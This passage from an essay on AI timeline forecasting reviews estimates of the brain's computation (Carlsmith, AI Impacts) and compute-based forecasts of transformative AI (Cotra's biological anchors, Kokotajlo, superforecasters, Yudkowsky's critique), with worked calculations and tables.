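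He used four methods and gave most weight to the first, which estimates the processing needed to model the brain's signals. A process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

1. The brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, and a neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds on average. Signals therefore arrive at synapses between 1e13 and 1e15 times a second.
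2. In the simplest model, an arriving signal raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount, which takes one addition, or 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP, to cover complications such as the changing flow of charged particles through the synapse. This gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.
3. Each of the 1e11 neurons must also "decide" whether to fire. The simple unit in an artificial neural network, updated every 10 milliseconds, takes 100 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the electrical currents in a neuron, takes about a million. Across the brain this again gives 1e13 to 1e17.
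4. Learning changes the strength of synapses. Common models of it take a few FLOP per change or about double the cost of running the network, so Carlsmith judged that 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving signal would cover learning too.

He rounded the total to between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s. He added nothing for the other kinds of signal that Dettmers had listed, because most are slow, spread over many cells at once, or rare. He cites an estimate that a non-neuronal brain cell uses about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron, which would be strange if such cells did most of the computing.

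The firing rate in the first step accounts for much of the difference from earlier estimates. Bostrom had assumed that signals cross each synapse 100 times a second. But in a 2003 study, Peter Lennie calculated that an average of even 1.8 firings a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He estimated the rate in the cortex at 0.16 firings a second. With a rate of 1 instead of 100, Bostrom's result would fall from 2.5e17 to 2.5e15.

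Carlsmith also counted processing only when a signal arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not a signal has arrived. At 1,000 updates a second and 1 FLOP per update, 1e14 to 1e15 synapses need 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s, so using fixed intervals can raise the estimate by three or four orders of magnitude.

The best evidence for a much higher figure came from a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues. They trained an artificial neural network to predict when a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex would fire, and the network needed seven layers to do this accurately. Running it takes about 2e10 FLOP/s, or 2e21 for 1e11 such neurons. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith found the result interesting but didn't give it much weight. A more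 thorough search might find a smaller network, and the researchers were trying to predict each firing to the millisecond, a precision the brain may not need. He also points out that predicting a neuron may be harder than doing its job, just as predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer even though the hurricane can't do everything the supercomputer can.

Other evidence suggests 1e13 is too high. In recordings from living brains, the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons can often be described by about ten variables. Some of this redundancy probably makes up for unreliable neurons, and a digital computer wouldn't need it. Carlsmith thought the reasons to go below his range were stronger than the reasons to go above it.

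These estimates were made without a good understanding of how brains work. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, an old microprocessor that engineers fully understand. They found interesting patterns but couldn't use them to work out how the chip processes information.

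### Scaling up from a part of the brain

Carlsmith's second method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales the computer's processing up to the whole brain, as Moravec had done with the retina. Moravec's program only detected edges and movement, at 1e9 calculations a second. The retina also anticipates motion, adapts to different levels of light and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks predict the retina's output on natural images better than older models do, but they need roughly 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s.

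The brain is 1e3 to 1e6 times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's retina figure gives 1e12 to 1e15 for the brain, and scaling up the neural networks' figures gives 1e16 to 1e20. Brain estimates based on the retina can therefore differ by eight orders of magnitude. The neural networks may need much more processing than the task requires, since nobody designed them to minimize it. Carlsmith took them as weak evidence that his range of 1e13 to 1e17 was too low.

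He also based an estimate on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, takes about 1e9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 1e10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex has 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, so if the network did everything the visual cortex does, the whole brain would need only 1e11 to 1e12 FLOP/s.

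But the visual cortex does much more than name pictures, and the network is worse at naming them than people are. If naming pictures is 1 per cent of the region's work and a network needs 100 times more processing to match people, the brain figure rises by a factor of 10,000, to between 1e15 and 1e16. Nobody knows the true share or the true multiple, so the method can support almost any figure in the range. Carlsmith concluded only that the visual cortex gives weak evidence that 1e13 to 1e17 isn't much too low.

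### The energy limit

The third method looks for an upper bound. Landauer's principle, a result from physics, sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information, and at body temperature this is about 3e-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. It therefore can't erase more than about 7e21 bits a second. (Sandberg did the same sum in 2016 with a smaller energy per bit and got about 2e22.)

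Turning this into a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming that a computer never needs more than about one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. Carlsmith didn't think the argument was conclusive, though some experts he spoke to were very confident in it or in similar arguments. He thought matching the brain was unlikely to take more FLOP/s than this limit.

If he is right, the more detailed models in the emulation roadmap use far more processing than necessary. A model that takes 1e25 FLOP/s to imitate a brain that erases fewer than 1e22 bits a second must be using most of its processing to simulate chemistry that doesn't affect thought. Dettmers's estimate of 1e21 is just below the limit, which would make the brain almost as efficient as physics permits. Carlsmith cites a 1998 estimate by Laughlin and colleagues that synapses and cells use 1e5 to 1e8 times the theoretical minimum energy. If that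 inefficiency applied to the whole brain, the limit would fall to about 1e14 to 1e17, close to his range from counting signals. This is only a rough calculation, since Laughlin and colleagues measured the energy used to carry information, not to compute with it.

### Measuring communication

Large computers often spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic, so operations per second can be a poor guide to what they can do. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains and computers by how fast they communicate internally, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS). In the standard test, a computer explores a huge random network of points and links, and its score is the number of links it follows each second.

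The brain can't run the test, but its neurons and synapses form a network, so AI Impacts, a group that researches when advanced AI might arrive, estimated its score in traversed edges per second (TEPS). It multiplied 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses by an average of 0.1 to 2 firings a second and got 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 TEPS. Sequoia, the best computer in November 2014, scored 2.3e13, within that range. At the prices of the time, matching the brain would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts guessed that the cost would fall tenfold every four years and so reach $100 an hour in about seven to thirteen years.

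These numbers cover only the signals that pass between neurons, and are based on the assumption that following a link in a computer is equivalent to sending a signal across a synapse. To convert them to FLOP/s, AI Impacts used the ratio in a few existing computers, which perform about 590 FLOP for every link they can follow. The resulting estimate, 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s, is Carlsmith's main example of his fourth method, though he said he hadn't checked such estimates.

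The TEPS estimate isn't independent of Carlsmith's, although AI Impacts recommended the measure partly because it is fairly independent of estimates based on computation. The links followed per second are the same signals arriving at synapses that Carlsmith counted in his first method, and he took his firing rate partly from AI Impacts. The two results differ because he budgeted 1 to 100 FLOP per signal and the conversion from TEPS uses 590. Engineers created the TEPS test because supercomputers had become much better at arithmetic than at moving data. If the brain has a different balance between the two, 590 is too high or too low, and we can't tell from computers alone.

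### What Carlsmith concluded

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent. These probabilities are his subjective judgments, and later critics disputed several of the inputs. He warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured lower figures.

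If 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, the hardware was already affordable in 2020. A V100 cost about $10,000, so ten of them would have supplied the arithmetic for about $100,000. But Carlsmith assumed that memory and the movement of data would never limit a machine's performance, and they often do. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a simulation on the scale of a human brain, would have needed 10,000 terabytes just to store the strengths of its synapses. He didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

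The right software may also be very hard to create, and Carlsmith did not estimate how hard. In modern AI, creating software mostly means training it. One image-recognition network he mentions uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify a picture but took 1e19 to train, a billion times as much. His colleague Ajeya Cotra was using his figures to estimate how much computation it would take to train human-level systems.

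Carlsmith's other main caveat is that "the brain's FLOP/s" can mean several things, and the three classes work differently under each. It might mean the least processing that any program needs to do what a brain does. No program could then be rated easy, because none can need less than the minimum. It might also mean the processing needed by a program that works the way the brain does. This meaning suits the scale best, because a program that works differently could need less and be rated easy. But someone has to decide how closely the program must resemble the brain, and the emulation roadmap shows that the estimate depends heavily on that choice.

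A third meaning is the processing needed by a program that people could realistically find. The brain figure would then include the difficulty of finding the program, but the scale is supposed to measure only processing. The last meaning is the specification the brain would have if it were a manufactured computer. Carlsmith thought this either turns into one of the first two meanings or raises new problems.

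### How the rating changes with the brain figure

If the brain figure is 1e15 FLOP/s, a program that needs 1e18 FLOP/s needs 1,000 times as much processing as the brain, which puts it on the boundary of the hard class. With a brain figure of 1e21, the same program needs a thousandth as much as the brain and is on the boundary of the easy class, although it still takes the same computer to run it. The table shows how four programs are rated under different brain figures.

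| Program needs | Brain figure 1e13 | Brain figure 1e15 | Brain figure 1e17 | Brain figure 1e21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e12 FLOP/s | Medium | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| 1e15 FLOP/s | Medium | Medium | Medium | Easy |
| 1e18 FLOP/s | Hard | Hard | Medium | Easy |
| 1e21 FLOP/s | Hard | Hard | Hard | Medium |

Even if the brain's true processing power lies within Carlsmith's main range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, most ratings near the middle of the scale depend on where in that range it lies. A program keeps the same rating across the whole range only if it needs 1e10 FLOP/s or less (easy), more than 1e14 but less than 1e16 (medium), or 1e20 or more (hard). Any other program's rating changes somewhere within the range.

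One way to deal with this is to give each class a probability. Suppose Carlsmith's degrees of confidence apply to the brain figure itself. This stretches them a little, since they concern how much processing is enough. The program needing 1e18 then has a better than even chance of being hard and a less than 10 per cent chance of being easy, with the remaining probability on medium.

People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same high figure. Dettmers assumed that AI would need about as much processing as the brain, so a brain figure of 1e21 meant that AI was a long way off. But if someone already knows how much processing a program needs, a higher brain figure only makes the program look easier. It doesn't change the price of running the program or the date when a computer can run it.

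Most later work has stayed with figures around 1e15 or 1e16, including Epoch AI's range of 1e14 to 1e16. Several methods give about 1e15: Kurzweil's cerebellum estimate, the top of Carlsmith's range with one FLOP per signal, and a simplified neuron model by Izhikevich that takes 13 FLOP per millisecond. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler also judged 1e15 to be enough, after comparing the processing used by systems for vision, speech recognition and translation with the parts of the brain that do similar work. These estimates agree partly because most of them multiply the same count of neurons or synapses. If neurons do as much processing as Beniaguev and colleagues' result suggests, several of the estimates will all be too low.

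## 2020 to 2022: from running a mind to training one

By 2020 the hardware to run a human-level system may have been affordable, but training one could take far more computation. If a network runs at 1e16 FLOP/s and needs 3e34 FLOP of training, a machine just fast enough to run it would take about 95 billion years to train it.

Those figures are central estimates from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy. The report measured difficulty by the compute needed to train a system, not the compute needed to run it. Cotra defines transformative AI (TAI) by its effect on the economy. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview about the report, the bar is AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast. In practice that is close to human-level AI, because Cotra thought a single system would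 have to automate a wide range of jobs or do the hardest parts of science and engineering, and that either would require it to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person.

She wanted to know how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, if researchers had two to five years to design it. She couldn't calculate this directly, so she derived six estimates from biological quantities, which she called anchors. When she announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

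### A lifetime of learning

The simplest anchor is the computation a brain does while a child grows up. Cotra allowed 1e9 seconds, or about 32 years, for a person to reach peak productivity:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

AI companies could already afford 1e24 FLOP, which would cost $10 million at Cotra's rough 2020 price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar. In 2019, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used about 1e23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft.

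But AI systems learn from far more experience than people do. A StarCraft professional trains for a few years, while AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 400,000 years. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, but it was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that depends on language. Babies may also be born with expectations about faces, objects and speech that a network has to learn.

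Cotra also drew on a comparison that Paul Christiano, one of her advisers, had made between human inventions and their natural counterparts. The inventions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy, but to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. She thought running a brain was more like using energy, and educating one more like manufacturing. She settled "somewhat arbitrarily" on a median of 1,000 times the anchor, or 1e27 FLOP.

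Then she adjusted for the fact that transformative AI didn't exist yet. If 1e24 FLOP were enough to train it, some company would probably have paid for that already. She ruled out anything below 1e23 FLOP and lowered the probability of amounts between 1e23 and 1e27, by less for larger amounts. This removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to about 1e28 FLOP. The adjustment assumes that companies would have recognised the opportunity, but a company could have had the money without knowing what to train.

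### Size, data and feedback

Cotra put most of her weight on three anchors that take the system's running compute from the brain and the rest from experience with neural networks. They share a formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the compute the system uses per subjective second, meaning the amount of experience a person would get through in a second. For a language model that is about three or four words, according to a summary by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. Cotra's central value is 1e16 FLOP, ten times her brain figure, because she expected the designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than brains.
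- P is the number of parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. The central value is 3e14.
- K × P^α is the number of data points the system must learn from. In a worked example Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.
- H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience that go into each data point.

Cotra worked out the number of parameters, P, from the FLOP/s needed to run the system, F. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input it processes. Cotra thought 0.1 to 10 inputs a second would be enough to match human speed, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and take about a quarter of a second to react. This gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a system running at 1e16 FLOP/s would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Her central value of 3e14 is close to the number of synapses in a brain.

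With α at 0.8, a network twice as large needs about 1.7 times as many data points and twice as much compute for each one, so total training compute rises about 3.5-fold. An error of one order of magnitude in the brain figure therefore produces an error of nearly two in the training estimate.

For 3e14 parameters, the formula gives about 6.5e14 data points, or roughly two per parameter. The compute for each data point depends on H, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty.

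### How long feedback takes

H is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether one version of a system is better than another. A network's prediction of the next word can be checked immediately, but a system learning to run a company might not get feedback on its decisions for years.

Cotra's main reason to expect long horizons was that transformative AI must pick up new skills quickly. Standard training methods needed huge numbers of examples and had not improved much in this respect for decades. She therefore expected developers to use meta-learning, which means training a system until it develops its own, better way of learning. Animals acquired their ability to learn through natural selection, which took about a generation, typically months or years, to test a small improvement.

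As an example, she estimated the cost of training a network to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. People need a few hours to get good at a new game, so she set H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guessed that the network would have to be somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, with F at 1e11 and P at 3e9:

3,600 × 1e11 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 2e25 FLOP

(Cotra's report gives 1e11 instead of 3e9 here, but only 3e9 produces her answer.) At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, this would cost $200 million. She wasn't surprised that nobody had paid that much for a machine that learns games.

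Developers might find ways to shorten the horizon. They can reward actions that usually lead to good results later, as adults praise children for doing homework. They can also break a long decision into short reasoning steps and train a system on those steps. Sometimes a system can manage without much long-term skill. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 had a training horizon of only about two minutes, but it beat people in matches of about 20 minutes because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

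Cotra's rough model of how far short-horizon training carries over gives very different answers depending on how the data is divided. Its horizons run from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times the last. A fixed share of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder goes to the next, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80 per cent and 4.4 years if it is 20 per cent.

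She divided the possibilities into three classes, each covering three orders of magnitude.

| Horizon | Range | Middle value | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 1e31 FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3e34 FLOP |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 1e38 FLOP |

Her text starts the long class at 8.8 hours, which must be a slip, because the class would then overlap the medium one. The medians are about 3.5 orders of magnitude apart. She combined a probability distribution for each input, so multiplying the central values doesn't reproduce her medians exactly. For the short class, it gives 2e32, which is twenty times her median.

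These classes form a scale of difficulty for training, much as easy, medium and hard do for running. All three assume running compute of 1e16 FLOP/s, which is medium on the original scale, so two systems with the same medium rating could differ ten-million-fold in the compute needed to train them. If we rated training against the 1e24 FLOP of a human lifetime, again with boundaries three orders of magnitude away, Cotra's medians for all three horizons would be hard.

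### The genome and evolution

The human genome contains about 7.5e8 bytes of information, which is tiny compared with 3e14 parameters. Evolution produced a compact set of instructions for building a large brain, and AI researchers might find something similar. Cotra's genome anchor sets P at 7.5e8, keeps F at 1e16 and assumes a horizon of 1 to 32 years. The median estimate is about 3e33 FLOP.

She doubted that researchers could design such a system soon, because each parameter would have to govern millions of operations at each step instead of 1 to 100. She thought the genome's size was more useful as a guess at how much a system must learn from slow feedback if it can learn everything else from fast feedback. But there was evidence against this too. A mouse's genome is about as large as a person's, so by this reasoning her video-game learner would have cost less than $3 million, yet researchers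 had tried to build systems that learn complex skills this way and failed.

The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animals' nervous systems since neurons first appeared. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 1e21 of them were alive at any time. If each performed 1e4 FLOP/s, together they performed 1e25 FLOP/s. Animals have had neurons for roughly 1e16 seconds, so the total is 1e41 FLOP. Doing that much computation in one year would take about 3e33 FLOP/s, which is within the range that Shulman and Bostrom had estimated for rerunning evolution in a year.

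Cotra thought engineers could probably do better than evolution. By her estimates, training AlphaStar took less computation than the world's animals do in one second. If AI training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish. Animal populations were also much larger than an efficient search would need, and a useful trait often made little difference to whether an animal survived.

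### Weighing the anchors

Cotra then gave each anchor a probability of being roughly the right guide to the minimum compute required. The third column below compares each anchor's median with AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP.

| Anchor | Median training compute | Orders of magnitude above AlphaStar | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 FLOP | 5 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1e31 FLOP | 8 | 20% |
| Genome | 3e33 FLOP | 10.5 | 10% |
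| Medium horizon | 3e34 FLOP | 11.5 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 1e38 FLOP | 15 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e41 FLOP | 18 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | Not estimated | Not estimated | 10% |

CeSIA swaps the weights for short and long horizons, which would make transformative AI look harder than Cotra thought it was.

She regarded the long-horizon anchor as the natural default because it assumes no shortcuts. She thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that it, or something needing less computation, would work. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected some of the shortcuts to help. These are personal judgments about hypotheses that contradict one another. In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, objected mainly to this "ecumenical" approach of combining them. The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude,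 so someone who accepts Cotra's arithmetic can reach a very different conclusion by changing the weights.

### A trillion times more compute

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo approached the same uncertainty differently. He fixed the amount of compute and asked what people could do with it, rather than asking how much transformative AI needs. In his story, a "Compute Fairy" visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster. DeepMind then spends 1e35 FLOP on its successor to AlphaStar instead of 1e23, and OpenAI does the same with GPT-3.

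*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* poses two questions. The first is what developers could build with 2020's ideas and 12 orders of magnitude more compute, and Kokotajlo suggests several possible projects. The second is how likely it is that some form of transformative AI would result. He thought most disagreement about when such AI would arrive came down to whether more compute would be enough by itself, and people answer the second question by giving a probability for that.

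This approach rates difficulty by the probability that 1e35 FLOP would be enough for transformative AI. Someone who answers 10 per cent thinks it probably needs more compute or new ideas. Cotra's estimates imply an answer of around 50 per cent. The anchors with medians below 1e35 FLOP have 65 per cent of her weight, but their distributions are wide and part of each lies above that amount. Asking people the same question for three, six and nine extra orders of magnitude would give a full distribution like hers.

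Kokotajlo's readers were more confident. Nearly everyone who answered his poll gave 80 per cent or more, though people who read long posts about AI timelines are an unusual group. He later described one way the extra compute could fail. Language models had improved predictably over about five orders of magnitude of compute, but the improvement might level off before another twelve. One reviewer complained that the enormous numbers are hard to interpret because we don't know what capabilities that much compute would produce. The same uncertainty affects Cotra's anchors, and she handles it by assuming that AI training resembles some biological process closely enough.

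Another reviewer thought Kokotajlo was assuming that so much compute would soon be available. In a reply to *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, Kokotajlo said he neither assumed nor believed this. His question covers only the first half of Cotra's method, which estimates the compute required with 2020's knowledge. The second half estimates when anyone could afford that compute.

### From compute to a date

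Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra estimated the most compute a developer could buy in each year and compared it with a probability distribution over the amount required for transformative AI. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution that falls below that year's limit.

The limit depends on two trends. She assumed that a dollar would buy 4e17 FLOP in 2025 and that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. She also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the leading economy's output.

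Better methods meanwhile reduce the compute required. In an earlier study of image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match the 2012 program AlexNet halved about every 16 months. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* notes that Cotra expected slower progress towards transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark. She used halving times of roughly two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. Kokotajlo, by contrast, argued that measuring progress on existing benchmarks misses the new abilities that better methods make possible.

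The table shows a simplified version of the calculation, with a halving time of three years for every anchor. The last column gives effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest training budget | Physical compute | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4e17 | $1 billion | 4e26 FLOP | 1e27 FLOP |
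| 2035 | 6e18 | $32 billion | 2e29 FLOP | 7e30 FLOP |
| 2050 | 4e20 | about $500 billion | 2e32 FLOP | 2e35 FLOP |

By 2035 developers would be close to the short-horizon median. By 2050 they would have passed the medium-horizon median and reached about the level of Kokotajlo's thought experiment. Most of the growth comes from physical compute, but without better methods developers would still be more than two orders of magnitude short of the medium-horizon median in 2050.

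In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled the result as about a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's summary on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the chance as 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Half of the remaining 20 per cent covers the possibility that every anchor is too low, in which case Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

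The method appealed to people partly because they could put their own assumptions into it. An admiring review posted below *Draft report on AI timelines* compares the method to a climate model, rather than a survey of experts or a line drawn through past temperatures. Someone who thinks data is the main limit can still use the framework by raising the compute requirement and replacing algorithmic progress with a trend in data gathering. This flexibility makes the framework hard to refute, because a failed forecast may only show that someone chose the wrong inputs. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work on the subject, called it the most informative forecast he knew of, though he warned that it was complicated and needed many assumptions.

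### Ten years sooner

In August 2022 Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15 to 35 per cent. She now gave 15 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2050. Her new median was 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*.

Her main reasons were that she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, she thought training with short horizons was more likely to be enough, and AI had improved faster than she expected. The first changes what she was forecasting, so part of the ten-year shift isn't evidence that human-level AI needs less compute than she had thought. The second bears directly on the three-step scale. Moving from a medium to a short horizon reduces the compute needed by about 3.5 orders of magnitude. In the simplified calculation above, effective compute grows by roughly that much in ten years.

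Cotra also listed reasons for delay, including regulation, the size of the investments required and the difficulty of turning a capable system into economic growth. A reader commenting on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* pointed out that she had missed another reason, which came from a 2022 DeepMind paper about a language model called Chinchilla. The paper found that developers should increase data in proportion to the number of parameters, with about 20 words or word fragments for each parameter. For 3e14 parameters, that means 6e15 data points, about nine times as many as Cotra's formula gives. This increase of about one order of magnitude is much smaller than the difference between two neighbouring horizon classes.

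### What the superforecasters expected

Prices and spending are easier to check than anchors because new evidence comes out every year. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which people forecast many quantities related to catastrophic risks and debated their answers. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Rose Hadshar and the institute compared some of the results with Cotra's inputs. They used the median answers of the superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions.

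| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run around 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Time for that cost to double | 2 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |

The two spending forecasts differ by a factor of almost 30 at the start, and the gap grows each year. The superforecasters' figures imply that the largest training run in 2050 would cost less than $300 million and use about 1e28 FLOP, roughly four orders of magnitude below the 2e32 that Cotra's inputs give. With the same gains in algorithmic efficiency, developers in 2050 would only just have reached the short-horizon median.

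Cotra and the forecasters disagreed about prices partly because Cotra expected new approaches such as optical computing, which uses light instead of electrical signals, to keep prices falling. The forecasters gave this less weight, citing physical limits and the growing difficulty of improving chips. On algorithmic efficiency, by contrast, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* concluded that Cotra had been too cautious and that halving times of 1.3 to 2.3 years were more likely.

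None of these inputs affects how much compute transformative AI would have needed with 2020's methods. A forecaster could accept all of Cotra's anchors and weights and still expect transformative AI decades later than she did, just by expecting companies to spend less. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reports that effective compute grew even faster than Cotra had assumed, so the superforecasters' slower trends were further off than hers.

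## 2021 to 2025: the dispute over the brain as a yardstick

The superforecasters kept Cotra's method and changed its inputs. In December 2021 Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the method itself was flawed, because knowing how much processing a brain does barely helps predict how much an AI will need. The essay is mostly an imaginary conversation in which he argues with forecasters from Moravec to Open Philanthropy.

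### Why a requirement belongs to an algorithm

How much processing a problem needs depends on the method used to solve it. A program that searches an alphabetical list of a million names from the top may need a million comparisons. If it instead checks the middle name, discards the half of the list that can't contain the right one and repeats this, it needs about twenty. Nobody knows the least processing that any method would need for intelligence. An accurate estimate of the brain's processing shows only that this minimum is no higher than the amount the brain uses.

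Yudkowsky's argument about forecasts of human-level AI runs as follows.

1. The date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge.
2. Available computing power rises steadily, and anyone can graph it. The power needed falls as people learn more, and AI becomes possible when the two lines cross. But nobody knows how to draw the falling line, so nobody can find the crossing.
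3. The brain gives us one data point, the processing that evolution's design uses. Engineers will build the first AI by very different means, so it could need more than a brain or less.
4. A forecast that starts from the brain therefore starts from the wrong fact. Using several biological quantities, or putting wide ranges around them, doesn't help.

Most of this depends on the third step, which Yudkowsky defended with an analogy to electricity. Nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, as a brain does. We know enough about how cells and chips use energy to see that comparing their power use is useless for predicting when it will arrive. He thought that anyone who knew as much about how brains and future AIs use computation would find comparing their computation useless too.

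The analogy is a good warning against assuming that equal resources give equal results, but a weaker argument against measuring computation. A program takes about the same number of operations on an old chip as on a new one, while the energy it uses can differ a thousandfold, so the number of operations is a better measure of the program than its power use.

Yudkowsky was also confident that a mind could run on much less processing than a brain uses. Neurons are slow, so recognising something at a glance can take no more than about 100 steps in a row, and the brain has to do a vast number of things at once. A fast chip can do the jobs of many slow parts one after another, but slow parts can't reproduce a long chain of fast steps. Some tasks that need little processing on a chip must therefore need a great deal in a brain. Neurons are also noisy, so exact arithmetic takes them a lot of processing.

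In a conversation that *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes, he guessed that people might eventually get human-level AI to run on a home computer from 1995, after a hundred or a thousand years of work. He thought a superintelligence could probably do it on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. By Moravec's figures for personal computers in the 1990s, even the 1995 machine is more than six orders of magnitude below 1e15 FLOP/s, so if he is right, human-level AI is very easy on the three-step scale. The claim about the 286 looks wrong. One critic calculated that the chip is too slow to process live video, which takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame. The chip can also address only 16 megabytes of memory.

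### The record of earlier forecasts

Yudkowsky also argued from earlier forecasts. He took Moravec to have predicted strong AI for about 2010. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in 2023. Around 2006, someone online estimated that evolution had used about 1e43 operations to produce the human brain, and concluded that AI was a long way off. Yudkowsky saw Cotra's report as the next in this series, in which each forecaster corrected the last one's choice of biological quantity but repeated the underlying mistake. He counted himself among these forecasters, because in 1999 he had called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that transforms itself into something far more intelligent. The writer Charles Platt had joked decades earlier that strong AI is always thirty years away, and Yudkowsky pointed out that Cotra's median of 2050 was exactly thirty years after her report.

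Several readers thought Yudkowsky had been unfair to Moravec. Christiano traced the 2010 date to a passage in which Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough computing power by then, and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. He read the forecast as somewhere between those dates. Kokotajlo passed on another reader's claim that *Mind Children* puts human-level machines forty years away, in 2028. When he skimmed the book, he found a forecast that personal computers would have human-equivalent computing power in forty years and that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty. Gwern added that the 1998 version treats cheap hardware as the point where serious research can start. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised his views between 1988 and 1998. On any of these readings, the forecast period has not ended, so the forecast can't count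 as a failure yet. Bostrom's guess of 2012 is a better example of a forecast that was right about the hardware but still got the date wrong.

Yudkowsky's objection to how Cotra handled better methods is stronger. She assumed that they would halve the compute required about every two to three years. If that rule had held, he argued, researchers in 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program with the methods of the day and 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that reached that level ten years later. But in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers. The leading entry for a $1 million machine-learning prize in 2007 averaged the answers of 107 separate models, because nobody knew how to get much more out of a single model by giving it more compute. A steady halving time doesn't account for new methods that make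 a task possible when no affordable amount of compute would have been enough before.

### How much of past progress came from compute

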